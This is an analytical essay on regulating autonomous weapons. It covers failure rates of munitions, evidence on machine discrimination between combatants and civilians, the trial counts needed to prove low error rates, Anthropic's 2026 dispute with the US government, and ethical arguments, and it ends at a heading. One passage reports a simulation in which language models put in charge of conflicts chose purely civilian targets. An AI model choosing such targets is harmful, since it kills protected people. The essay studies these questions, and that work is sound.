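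Textron's Sensor Fuzed Weapon allows a rough comparison between the two kinds of rule. The United States stayed out of the treaty, but Congress had banned exports of cluster munitions that failed more than 1% of the time. The weapon passed that test, and the American government sold it to Saudi Arabia. In Yemen in 2015, Human Rights Watch found examples whose submunitions had failed to separate from their canisters or to explode, and doubted that the weapon met the 1% limit in use. This evidence has the same weakness as the Lebanese evidence, because it comes from a handful of sites where people had already found duds. Still, a weapon that met the failure-rate limit had again left explosives on the ground, and the treaty's limits on the number and weight of submunitions would have barred it.

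Much less is known about the exempt shells. Ukraine has fired both kinds at Russian vehicles since 2022, but there seems to be no public survey, like the one in Lebanon, of how many submunitions failed or what they hit. Makers are unlikely to fill the gap with tests, because firing enough of these weapons to get a statistically sound result would cost too much, as King and colleagues judged. States exempted the shells without knowing how often they strike the wrong vehicle. In 2025, Norwegian People's Aid still listed sensor-fused weapons among the alternatives it would prefer armies to buy, while denying that any bomblet could achieve a 1% failure rate in combat.

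States that stayed outside the treaty sought a weaker agreement in the CCW. The United Nations (2010) circulated a draft protocol that would have exempted weapons described in a technical annex, but governments never adopted it.

### Features in place of rates

A dud rate is easier to measure than a rate of wrongful strikes. A dud stays where it fell, and anyone trained can recognise it without knowing its intended target, so researchers could count duds a year after the war. After a drone strike, investigators would have to establish whether each person killed had been a fighter, and they would find no trace of the people the drone correctly spared. If states could not agree on how to verify dud rates, a treaty that permitted anti-personnel autonomous weapons below a fixed rate of wrongful strikes would probably face at least as much trouble.

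Supporters of a threshold could answer that the M85 study found a flaw in the testing, which doesn't rule out a threshold. Armies could have tested on soft ground, with stronger charges, and published all the results. Some governments might test a classifier this thoroughly, particularly if they could safely replay recorded footage thousands of times. But Norway had tested more openly than most countries, and it learned how little its results showed about performance in combat only after a war in another country.

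States could instead copy Article 2(2)(c) and require features. For a drone, these might include a short maximum flight time, a small number of munitions, a fixed area of operation and a link that lets a person stop it. The ICRC already proposes similar limits for machines that attack objects. These limits would cap the harm a drone could do if its classifier were worse than its makers believed, much as the limit of nine submunitions caps the number of duds from one shell.

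Such limits would do almost nothing to regulate how well a weapon tells combatants from civilians. A treaty could require every drone to classify a person before firing, but a drone that mistook half the farmers it saw for fighters would still comply. An inspector also could not see a better classifier the way one can see a heavier submunition. Two drones with the same weight, camera and battery can run different software, and their owner can replace that software after the inspection.

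## Whether a machine's discrimination can be measured before use

Inspectors could test a classifier by showing it thousands of soldiers and civilians and counting its mistakes, even if they cannot judge it from outside the drone. A capability threshold requires such a test, whether it compares machines with soldiers or sets a fixed limit. Judging each use also requires one, because a commander has to know whom the machine is likely to hit by mistake. Researchers have published a fair amount on how well machines find military vehicles, but very little on how well they tell combatants from civilians.

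### Recognising vehicles

Ukraine probably has more combat experience with machine recognition than any other country. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. It reports that onboard drone software now recognises targets from about 1 km away in combat, up from 300 metres. Engineers train small models on small sets of footage, so the models run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly. Citing the defence ministry, Euromaidan Press (June 2026) described drones that distinguish types of military equipment in live video and place a tracking marker on a valid target.

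None of this is an error rate. A commander who knows that the software can spot a tank from 1 km away still doesn't know how often it mistakes a tractor for one. CSIS also reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. That figure measures whether drones reach their targets, which is closer to accuracy than to discrimination. At the time of the study, people still decided whether to strike.

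*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled test. Researchers from European defence companies and research institutes ran eight families of publicly available detection software on military footage that could not have been in the software's training data. The footage came from a military site in France and a test facility in Norway, and trees or rain partly hid some of the people and vehicles. The best detector reached an average precision of 29%. Average precision runs from 0% to 100% and is higher when software finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. A detection counted only if the software's box around the object overlapped enough with one that a person had drawn. On a stricter version of the score, no detector reached 10% for small objects seen from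 the air, though all the unmodified ones reached at least 58% for people who filled a large part of the picture.

An army's own software, trained on its own footage, would presumably do much better, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still essential. Some detectors also scored lower because their boxes left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter in battle. A more serious limit here is that the researchers merged tanks, cars and vans into one class called "vehicle", and put everyone on foot into another called "person", so that they could compare software trained on civilian pictures. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a detector could tell combatants from civilians, and the researchers note that a human operator would still have to assess the threat.

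### Judging people

*Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) comes slightly closer to measuring discrimination. It reports on a detector trained on 1,700 drone images with seven labels, one of which was "soldier". Depending on the viewing conditions, between 62% and 75% of the detections were correct, and the detector found between 56% and 67% of the objects it should have found. These figures are averages across all seven labels, which also included tanks and radars. There was no label for civilians, so the scores don't measure how often the software would label a farmer as a soldier.

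Even less has been published on recognising surrender. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows software finding red crosses on the tents and trucks of a military hospital, and argues that recognising basic signs of surrender is harder but not impossible. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes building a training set from the many combat videos on the internet. The software would learn to recognise people who are fighting and treat everyone else as protected, which fits the presumption of civilian status. Neither paper tests whether a machine can recognise a surrendering soldier, and there seems to be no published test of this. Footage for one probably exists, since the CSIS study opens with a Russian prisoner who saw only drones until he surrendered.

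General-purpose models that process both images and text might eventually do better, because they can take in a whole scene. In *MM-UAVBench* (2025), a set of questions about drone pictures, people averaged 80% and the top-ranked model 55%. On the questions about intent, people scored 89% and that model 50%, where guessing would have scored 25%. Newer models have replaced the ones in that test, so the gap may have narrowed a good deal. Such models can also fail in ways unrelated to recognition. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put three language models in charge of simulated conflicts and counted how often each chose purely civilian targets. The rates differed between models, although the task did not require them to recognize anything through a camera.

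The best-known error rate for a machine that judges people comes from Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing interviews with intelligence officers, that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. Lavender advised officers and was not itself a weapon, and the army denied using software to identify militants. If the report is right, about one in ten of the people flagged did not belong to an armed group, but that fraction could be quite different in a place where members of armed groups make up a larger or smaller share of the population. The officers who checked the names also relied on intelligence, which may have contained the same mistakes.

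Project Maven, an American programme that brings AI into targeting, likewise leaves the decision to people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose when US forces introduced Maven. A companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), adds that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. The rise alone does not prove that Maven caused it, since the war may have changed in other ways at the same time. Advocates had claimed that Maven reduced harm, but they had no measurement to support this.

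### Best performance and consistent performance

Most tests of image recognition report an average score, which can hide how a model performs when it has to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a non-military test by researchers at Google, measures that difference. Its 544 questions include tasks such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote the questions in groups of four close variants and put each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers to all four variants on four tries each, the same models averaged 86%.

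The researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so failures are more common here than they would be on a random set of easy questions. The kind of failure matters more for weapons, and 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects, and they repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects. A drone would need similar skills to see whether a man is pointing a rifle or has laid it on the ground. More reasoning raised the consistency of one Google model by 42 percentage points on mathematical tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

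The failures also clustered on a few questions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all sixteen answers in a group right about 70% of the time. It did so 92% of the time, because it answered nearly all the questions correctly every time and repeatedly failed the same few. A test that happened to leave out those few questions would have given the model a perfect score.

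### How many trials a proof takes

Statistics sets a minimum size for any test of a rare error. Let *e* be the share of civilians whom the software wrongly flags as targets. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a mistake is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If the inspector sees no mistakes, any value of *e* that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely can be ruled out with 95% confidence. For small *e*, the chance falls to 5% when *n* × *e* is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

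with no mistakes in *n* trials, *e* is below about 3/*n*

To keep 99% of its strikes lawful in the valley, the drone could flag no more than 1 civilian in 2,000, and showing that takes about 6,000 trials without a mistake. Every one of them needs a protected person in front of the sensor, because trials with enemy soldiers measure only how many lawful targets the drone misses. The same calculation for the other invented places gives very different workloads:

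| Place | False alarm rate needed | Trials without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Front line | 1 in 12 | About 35 |
| Contested village | 1 in 105 | About 315 |
| The valley | 1 in 2,000 | About 6,000 |
| Market town | 1 in 105,000 | About 315,000 |

Proving that a drone meets the valley's limit takes about 9,500 trials if it makes one mistake, and about 15,500 if it makes three. Manufacturers would rightly object that requiring a clean run of 6,000 would fail some good machines. A drone that errs only once in 20,000 civilians, a tenth of the error rate allowed, would still make at least one mistake in such a run about a quarter of the time, and its manufacturer would want to try again. But a drone with an error rate just above the limit has roughly a 5% chance of passing by luck on each try, so after 14 tries it would more likely than not have passed at least once. An inspector would therefore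 have to count every attempt and use new people for each.

All of this assumes independent trials, which are much scarcer than pictures. The 6,000 trials might be 100 pictures each of 60 villagers. A standard correction divides the number of pictures by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of pictures per person and *r*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly errors on the same person are correlated. If *r* is 0.5, the 6,000 pictures are worth about 119 independent ones, enough to show an error rate below 1 in 40. The footage that Liezenga and colleagues used has the same structure, with 3,316 frames from only 80 videos.

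A good test result can easily mislead. In the simulated air-defence exercise in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a language model sent defending drones against intruders while birds and civilian drones were also flying. It saw a harmless object in 361 rounds and sent a defender after one only twice. Even if those rounds had been independent, the true error rate could be as high as 1 in 57. The rounds were not independent, because they came from a handful of simulated runs, each with one bird and two civilian drones, so the uncertainty is greater.

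Testers would also have to repeat the trials for each group that the software might treat differently. A test on 6,000 villagers, of whom ten are herders with rifles, would show almost nothing about how the software treats herders. If the limit is to protect herders as well, testers would need about 6,000 trials with herders alone, and more if the drone is to fly at night.

### What a clean test leaves out

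The rule of 3/*n* applies only to the conditions from which the trials came. In one small example, Liezenga and colleagues retrained a detector on drone footage of Chinese cities. Its average precision rose from 17.5% to 27.1% on their own aerial footage but fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on footage from the ground. Norway's tests of the M85 bomblet misled its army because the results did not hold in other conditions. More trials in the same conditions would not help. Even after 6,000 clean trials in a dry valley, an army could only guess at the drone's error rate in snow.

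An enemy makes this worse by looking for conditions in which the software fails. Perhaps one clothing pattern in 10,000 makes the classifier mistake a soldier for a civilian. A random test would probably miss it, and it would barely change the measured error rate, but once the enemy found it, every soldier would wear it. The air-defence exercise included a similar disguise, a drone with flapping wings that engineers had built from a preserved bird. An army that loses men to soldiers dressed as civilians may also lower the confidence its drones need before they strike, which would make them more likely to hit civilians. The ICRC adds the risks of hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

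Software updates limit how long a test result stays valid. CSIS reports that recognition software in Ukraine needs a constant supply of new combat footage because the enemy keeps changing its methods of evasion. If an army froze its classifier after a test, the classifier would therefore get worse, but if the army updated it, it would be using software that nobody had tested. Engineers could test each new version on the old footage, which takes hours rather than months. But if they keep adjusting the software until it passes, they are in effect training it on that footage, and passing no longer shows how well it would perform on new footage.

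Testers also need to know who the people in the test really were. If actors play the farmers and soldiers, the testers know the right answers, but the scenes may be unrealistic. With real footage, somebody has to label each person afterwards. The soldiers in Kunar who fired on girls cutting grass would have labelled them as fighters, and software that agreed with the soldiers would have been scored as correct. If 1 label in 100 is wrong, no test that uses the labels can establish an error rate of 1 in 2,000. Even test questions about mugs can be faulty, and their answers are easier to check than the loyalties of a man in a two-year-old video. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of questions that people had found easy and threw out 115 because questions were ambiguous, reference answers were wrong or variants had changed the task.

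### Legal weapons reviews

States already have a procedure in which a reviewer could ask for this evidence. Additional Protocol I requires each party, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances, so each state reviews its own weapons. According to the ICRC, the reviewer must be satisfied that the weapon would be lawful in its normal or expected circumstances of use, and can reach that view only if the weapon is understandable, predictable and explainable.

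The ICRC's account implies that the reviewer of an autonomous weapon would need to know how reliable each step is, from the target profile to the final shot, and how night, weather and enemy countermeasures affect that reliability. The ICRC draws a comparison with a laser-guided bomb, whose user has to understand how smoke affects the laser. In a 2021 paper, the chair of the CCW group asked for "sufficient confidence" about a weapon's effects but did not put a number on it, so a reviewer who accepts 300 trials without an error and one who demands 6,000 could both claim to have followed the rule.

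Any change to how a weapon works or to its effects requires a new review. The ICRC applies this rule to machine learning that changes how a system selects or strikes targets. An army that retrains its drones every few weeks would then have to review them every few weeks, and a review that quick probably could not include thousands of new trials. The ICRC considers reviews essential but no substitute for agreed international limits, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires of these weapons.

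### The dispute between Anthropic and the US government

In February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, publicly refused to let the US government, a customer, use them in fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), who heads the company, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that it refused because frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough". He did not object to such weapons in principle and wrote that they might prove critical for national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Department of War to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

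According to Amodei, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) would contract only with companies that agreed to "any lawful use". It threatened to drop Anthropic from its systems, label the company a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its restrictions, which also covered mass domestic surveillance of Americans. In a reply to comments by the Secretary of War, Anthropic repeated that using current models in this way would endanger American troops and civilians, and called the threatened label unprecedented for an American company.

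Anthropic does not give an error rate in either statement or say what evidence would change its position. Both statements also concern large general-purpose models, not the small recognition models that Ukrainian engineers put on drones, so they do not show that a narrow classifier is unfit for a narrow task. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model that appeared after the statements, answered whole groups of questions consistently 74% of the time, compared with 50% for the version before it. That is a large improvement but still far below 1,999 in 2,000.

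The government's phrase does not settle the matter either, because whether a use is lawful depends partly on how often the weapon will strike the wrong people. Someone has to judge that before the use can be called lawful, and the dispute was really over who. A supplier knows the model better than the army does, but the army knows the battlefield, and neither has published a test of the model in battlefield conditions.

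### Simulation, field logs and narrow approvals

Defenders of a threshold can answer many of these difficulties, most obviously by using simulation. A simulator can show a classifier 315,000 simulated villagers in an afternoon, in any weather, with known identities and without harming anyone. Simulation is particularly good at finding faults. Kelly and colleagues found failures by making small changes to a scene, and a simulator could make millions of such changes to the angle of a rifle or a sickle.

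Simulation is much less good at proving that no faults remain, because the result depends on how faithful the simulated world is. Shuvo and colleagues made their "thermal" pictures by recolouring ordinary photographs so that bright things looked hot. A sunlit wall would therefore look hotter than a warm engine in the shade. Their software also did better on imitation night-vision pictures than on plain grey versions of the same photographs, but that probably doesn't show how it would perform in real darkness. Serious military simulators are no doubt better, but an army would have to check them against real footage, which means running many of the trials that the simulator was supposed to replace.

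Logs from the field avoid that problem. An army could fly the drone over the valley with its weapon disconnected, record whom it would have struck, and compare the record with what people later learned about them. With 950 civilians passing through each week, the army would collect 6,000 encounters in under seven weeks, in the place where it would use the drone, with the actual mix of people and a real enemy. Ukraine's practice of leaving the decision to an operator produces similar evidence as a by-product, since each decision could be compared with the software's suggestion. However, many of the 6,000 encounters would be with the same villagers going to the same fields, so there would be far fewer independent trials. The army would also have to find out who the people were, and it would be the only judge of the results unless it let outsiders see the logs.

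Narrow approvals seem to be the strongest reply, because they leave less to prove. A reviewer could approve software for only one type of target in one kind of place. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target by itself but relied on a map that people had drawn. A map could also mark where an approval applies. Testing looks manageable for tanks in a desert, because testers can drive tanks, lorries and tractors past the sensor as often as they like, and nobody would dispute which vehicles were tanks.

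When the targets are people, a narrow approval shortens the test but makes the approval depend on who is in the area. At the hypothetical front line, 35 error-free trials would be enough only because 900 of every 1,000 people there were combatants. If half of the civilians from a nearby town fled through the trenches one night, the share of combatants would fall sharply, and the 35 trials would no longer support the approval. The army would therefore need current, reliable knowledge of who was in the area, which no test of the drone can provide.

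## Whether perfect discrimination would be enough

Suppose engineers have overcome all these difficulties, and the drone in the valley never strikes a protected person. It recognises herders, children, the soldier who has begun to raise his hands and the wounded man crawling towards treatment. It even correctly identifies why the civilian is stealing rifles. It never misses, and its charge is too small to hurt anyone near the target. If an army may deploy this drone, all that remains is to decide how close to it a real machine must come. If deploying it would still be wrong, a capability threshold alone cannot settle whether a machine may decide to kill.

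The drone kills only enemy fighters who are still in the fight. One of them is a guard at the edge of the valley, awake, armed and in uniform. A sniper or a gun crew could lawfully kill him, so when the drone kills him instead, any complaint he has must be about how he was killed.

Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that campaigners succeeded against landmines and cluster munitions by arguing that these weapons can't distinguish combatants from civilians, but that the same argument against autonomous weapons implies that a machine becomes acceptable once it can. They would make human dignity the main argument instead.

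### Dignity

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, raised the question early. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong even if they obeyed the law and saved lives overall. If so, no level of technical competence could justify using them. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) likewise holds that the objection would remain if the machines made no errors. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

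1. Every person has inherent worth, including an enemy soldier.
2. Whether a killing respects that worth depends on the process behind it as well as on who dies.
3. The process respects it only if whoever decides to kill understands the value of a life.
4. A machine cannot understand this, because it cannot suffer, grieve or die.
5. When an autonomous weapon strikes, the machine makes the decision.

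The drone therefore violates the guard's dignity, even though he was a lawful target. Human Rights Watch adds that engineers reduce him to data points long before anyone meets him.

Artillery is the obvious counterexample to the third premise. A shell can't understand killing, and a gun crew firing at a trench may not know how many people are in it. If the premise requires someone to think about each person who dies, most shelling is wrong by that standard. If it requires only that someone who understands killing decides to attack the enemy in a certain place, the officer who launches the drone seems to satisfy it too.

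Heyns offers a partial answer when he objects that delegation rules out a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". A gun crew cannot consider the guard as an individual because it cannot see him. The drone has a camera on him, so a person could look, but the army has arranged for nobody to do so. This version of the argument does not count against artillery, but it applies only where the drone has a working link to an operator.

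Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, defends a broader rule by comparing killing in war with trials in court. Asaro argues that a machine could not justifiably replace a judge, however well it performed, because defendants have a right to question the rules and appeal to human understanding. Asaro thinks that killing without human judgement is arbitrary for similar reasons. The comparison is weak in the guard's case, because the guard would get no hearing from a human sniper either. It is also hard to see why a machine would be killing arbitrarily if it killed only people whom the law allows soldiers to kill, unless "arbitrary" just means that no human judged the case.

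Civilians have dignity as well. Suppose a patrol sent in place of the drone would kill the guard and, by mistake, a herder's daughter. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* is by the philosophers Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom had earlier argued that a machine that spared her would show more respect for people than the patrol. Even the guard would benefit, because he could count on the drone to hold fire if he surrendered.

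The philosopher Robert Sparrow replied that some weapons are evil in themselves, however many civilians they spare. Skerker and colleagues find this unconvincing, because poison gas and napalm came to be called evil for causing gratuitous suffering, which a drone need not do.

Asaro has a better reply, which is to let the software advise a person. If the perfect drone proposes targets and an operator can only approve or refuse them, the operator cannot cause a wrongful strike, because the drone never proposes one. The herder's daughter is as safe as she would be if the drone decided alone. The army loses some time and a few lawful targets, but while the link works, it doesn't need to remove the operator to protect civilians. If the enemy jams the link, the alternative to letting the drone decide may be artillery, and then her dignity is a reason against Asaro's rule.

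Asaro also requires that the operator have enough time, training and information to deliberate, and warns that someone who merely approves a stream of targets may be no better than an automaton. An operator who knew that the drone was never wrong would have little reason to look closely, except to decide whether to spare someone the law allows the army to kill.

### Responsibility

Sparrow's 2007 article "Killer Robots" made responsibility central to the debate. Skerker and colleagues set out its argument in steps:

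1. A state may wage war only if it can justly hold someone morally responsible for the enemy deaths it causes.
2. It cannot justly hold the programmer or the commanding officer responsible for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes.
3. It cannot justly hold the machine responsible.
4. There is no other plausible candidate.

So nobody is responsible, and a state that fights this way treats its enemies like vermin. The second premise is plausible only because Sparrow had in mind machines with almost human agency.

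Perfect discrimination undermines much of this. Purves and Jenkins had argued that if a machine never makes mistakes, it is hard to see why it would matter that nobody could answer for a mistake. But the first premise covers lawful killings too, so someone must still answer for the guard. The officer who launched the drone is an obvious candidate. The officer knew it would kill only enemy fighters, but not which ones. A gun crew often knows less about whom its shells will hit.

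Sparrow later argued that the machine's own agency comes between the officer and the death, so that in a fundamental sense nobody decides whether the guard lives. Skerker and colleagues doubt this, and note that Sparrow acknowledged the difficulty. It is unclear how anything less than a full moral agent could come between the officer and the killing, and a full moral agent could be held responsible for it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the third premise more directly, arguing that useful military robots would need to respond appropriately to blame. However, a machine could change its behaviour in response to blame without deserving it.

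Heyns thinks a human must reckon with each life lost, and cites history in support. After the world wars, the leaders who had made the central military decisions founded the United Nations to prevent another. But those leaders had decided on campaigns, and other people had done most of the killing. At most, the example shows the value of making people answer for sending forces into battle, and a commander can also answer for launching drones.

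The argument has more force against machines that make mistakes. Heyns observes that commanders are traditionally liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known of it and failed to act, and they may not understand a machine's software well enough to be liable under that rule. He suggests assigning responsibility before deployment, dividing it among several people, and requiring a review of the footage after every killing, whoever the victim was. If such measures worked, they would close the gap in responsibility without a ban, but Heyns would treat the weapon as unlawful if none did.

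### The right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and a third philosopher, Bradley Strawser, proposed an argument that does not depend on finding someone to blame:

1. Whoever kills in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
3. A machine has none of these.

So even a machine that made moral decisions as well as a person does would fail the test. The first premise has a long history, since Augustine and Aquinas cared about a soldier's inner disposition as well as his conduct.

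But *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that an army should prefer a weapon that has no motives, good or bad, to troops who will probably, but not certainly, kill from good ones. James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects the argument as unsound. Its first premise seems too strong. A sniper who shoots the guard out of hatred for his nation may be a worse person than a comrade who shoots from duty, but the guard is a lawful target for both. The tired, frightened and biased soldiers whom Heller describes would often fail to act for the right reasons too.

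Skerker and colleagues try to repair the argument by making the capacity to act for moral reasons matter, whether or not the soldier uses it. They begin from a traditional and disputed doctrine, that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal moral right to kill each other:

1. Killing someone normally violates that person's right not to be attacked.
2. Soldiers on both sides in effect give up this right to each other, so that each can defend a state.
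3. People can give up such a right only to someone capable of bearing duties, which requires an appreciation of the value of life.
4. A machine cannot bear duties, even if it imitates perfectly someone who can.
5. An officer cannot pass the permission on to something that could not have received it.

The guard has given up his right not to be killed by enemy soldiers, but this does not entitle them to hand the killing over to a drone. Similarly, a client who lets an accountant see her tax papers has not agreed to let the accountant send them to another firm, and an executive cannot hand a negotiation to a seven-year-old daughter. The guard may therefore resent the officer who launched the drone, even though he could not reasonably resent a sniper.

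If this is right, even a machine that discriminates perfectly has no legitimate targets. In terms of the earlier calculations, the base rate is zero everywhere, and no classifier can compensate for that.

The second premise can be disputed. Nobody signed this agreement, so philosophers infer its terms from what would benefit soldiers on both sides. A soldier choosing between enemies might well prefer a drone that always recognises surrender to a frightened recruit who sometimes does not. He could then agree that enemy officers may use such drones against him, just as he in effect agrees that they may use guns. Skerker and colleagues answer that an officer who fires a gun targets the guard, while an officer who launches the drone leaves the targeting to the machine. Their argument depends mostly on that distinction, as does the fifth premise of the dignity argument.

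They acknowledge the argument's limits. They do not defend the doctrine of equal combatants, and they offer their account partly to explain why many people find these weapons grotesque. One of the three does not share the feeling that death by robot is worse than death by terrorist. They decline to say whether the wrong done to soldiers outweighs the lives that machines might save.

### Mercy

The law permits soldiers to kill the guard but does not require any particular soldier to do so. A sniper who sees him reading a letter from home may decide not to fire. The argument from mercy is that the chance of being spared has value, that it depends on someone who can feel compassion, and that using the drone would remove it. Heyns worries about replacing soldiers, some of whom show "grace and compassion", with machines that never fall below the minimum standard but cannot rise above it. Human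 Rights Watch cites research by a former US Army Ranger, who found that most men strongly resist killing, sometimes even when resisting means losing their own lives.

Engineers could program the drone to spare anyone who was asleep, unarmed or reading, and it might do so more reliably than a sniper. Human Rights Watch would deny that this was compassion, but it would still save the guard's life. The freedom that lets a sniper spare him also lets the sniper be cruel. If nobody owes the guard mercy, he is not wronged when a drone fails to spare him, although the war may be worse without mercy.

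Mercy may matter more for the people who send the drone. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise those who use them as well as those they kill, because official authorisation and routine wear down moral restraint. This objection does not depend on the guard having a complaint, so it would remain even if discrimination were perfect. But it is partly a prediction about how soldiers and governments will behave, and remotely piloted drones and artillery might have similar effects.

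### The mine and the shell

Heyns writes that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death, and adds that this was among the reasons for banning landmines. The evidence for the landmine claim is thin, since he cites Asaro, whose published article does not say this. Asaro writes that earlier treaties concerned particular weapons and their effects, or weapons that were necessarily indiscriminate, and that a treaty about how the decision to kill is made would therefore be novel. Elsewhere in his report, Heyns himself lists the mine ban among treaties based on indiscriminate effects.

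This reason could be sound even if the treaty's makers did not have it in mind. Suppose a mine kills a farmer. The fact that she was a civilian is enough to explain why her death was wrong. Most people would think the killing worse if a sentry had recognised her as a farmer and shot her anyway, even though a human would then have considered her case. Someone might object on her behalf that nobody asked whether she was a civilian, which is a complaint about the failure to distinguish.

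The guard is a better test because he is a lawful target. If a mine kills him, there may be two objections that do not depend on the mine being mechanical. Mines cause especially cruel wounds, and a mine would have exploded even if he had surrendered, whereas a gun crew that saw a white flag could have stopped firing. If he is still fighting and dies instantly, neither objection applies, and the mine differs from a shell only in that nobody decided to attack at that moment. Under the treaty, that difference is decisive for a Claymore but not for an anti-vehicle mine.

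The arguments give different answers about whether the guard has a complaint of this kind:

| Argument | A shell kills him | A mine kills him | The perfect drone kills him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | No, the gun crew decided to attack | Yes, nobody decided at the time | Yes |
| Responsibility | No | Probably not, because whoever laid the mine can answer for it | Yes |
| Right reasons | Not if the crew had the right reasons | Probably not, because only the reasons of whoever laid it count | Yes |
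| Rights given up to enemy soldiers | No | No, the mine is only a means | Yes |

The last row follows from a concession by Skerker and colleagues, who accept that an unsophisticated weapon is merely the means by which a soldier kills. A pressure mine is about as unsophisticated as weapons get. On their argument, a mine that explodes under anyone does the guard no special wrong, but one that recognised him as an enemy soldier might. Australia's combatant-only mine could therefore have wronged soldiers in a way that ordinary mines did not.

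Defenders can accept this, because an army delegates a judgement only when its weapon can make something like one. The harm that ordinary mines do to civilians is reason enough to ban them. But then the mine ban offers little support for the arguments about responsibility, reasons or rights. Only the dignity argument clearly counts against both the mine and the perfect drone, and it does so by giving great weight to the moment when somebody decides.

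### What happens to the four positions

If any of these arguments holds without exception, states should ban machines that select people to kill, however well they discriminate. Thresholds would still be useful for software that advises an operator. But the same reasoning would count against the ICRC's position that machines may be allowed to destroy tanks, since the crew would die without anyone deciding on that strike. The ICRC would have to defend that position with its legal argument about objects whose status is stable.

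The arguments might instead identify a real wrong that saving enough lives could outweigh. There would then still be a threshold, but matching soldiers would not meet it, because a machine that only matched them would strike as many civilians as they did and also wrong every enemy soldier it killed. States would need to decide how many more civilians the machine must spare than soldiers do to justify that wrong.

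If all the arguments fail, an army may use the perfect drone. The comparative threshold, the fixed limit and the judgement of each use would all allow it and differ only over machines that make mistakes. A ban could still be justified because no real machine comes close to perfection, or because nobody could prove that one had. Its supporters would then rely on facts about technology and testing that could change.

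The arguments do not clearly show that the drone wrongs the guard more than a shell would. They better support keeping an operator who can look at him and refuse to fire, because with a perfect machine that refusal would never lead to a civilian's death. If the machine is imperfect, an attentive operator might also catch some of its mistakes. The case for full autonomy is therefore strongest where the link to the operator has failed and the alternative would kill more civilians.

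## Which kind of rule states will accept and keep

An army will keep to a rule about a weapon if it expects its enemies to do the same, or if it can manage without the weapon. The mine ban has relied mostly on its members being able to manage without mines, because Russia, China and the United States never joined. Five members, all neighbours of Russia, have now left it. In November 2026, CCW members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

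### Bans and thresholds between rivals

Suppose two neighbouring states that distrust each other agree on a limit of one wrongful strike in 100, and a drone kills a farmer near their border. The death does not prove a breach, because a drone that just meets the limit will still make one wrongful strike in every 100 on average. Even three wrongful strikes in 100 would be weak evidence, since a drone with an error rate of exactly 1% would make three or more about 8% of the time. To show a breach, the farmer's government would need reliable records of several hundred strikes, including the lawful ones, and only the attacker has those.

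A breach of the mine ban is much easier to recognise. A member state breaks the treaty by laying an anti-personnel mine, whether or not anyone steps on it, and a villager can photograph the evidence. The remaining questions are who laid it and when. A ban on machines that target people would be harder to enforce, because the wreckage of a drone may not show whether an operator chose the victim.

Thresholds also go out of date. An error rate that only the best machines can reach in 2027 might be easy for all machines to reach in 2035, and states would then have to negotiate a lower one. In a forum that works by consensus, any government that had bought thousands of drones built to the old standard could block the change. A ban needs no such revision, but it can lose support as machines improve if its defenders have justified it mainly by the machines' mistakes.

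Armies can evade both kinds of rule. Under an accuracy threshold, they could choose an easy test, or lower their official error rate by recording dead civilians as fighters. Under a ban, they could keep an operator who approves every target without looking. But that operator could still refuse, and the drone would need a working link to the operator.

### The mine ban's record

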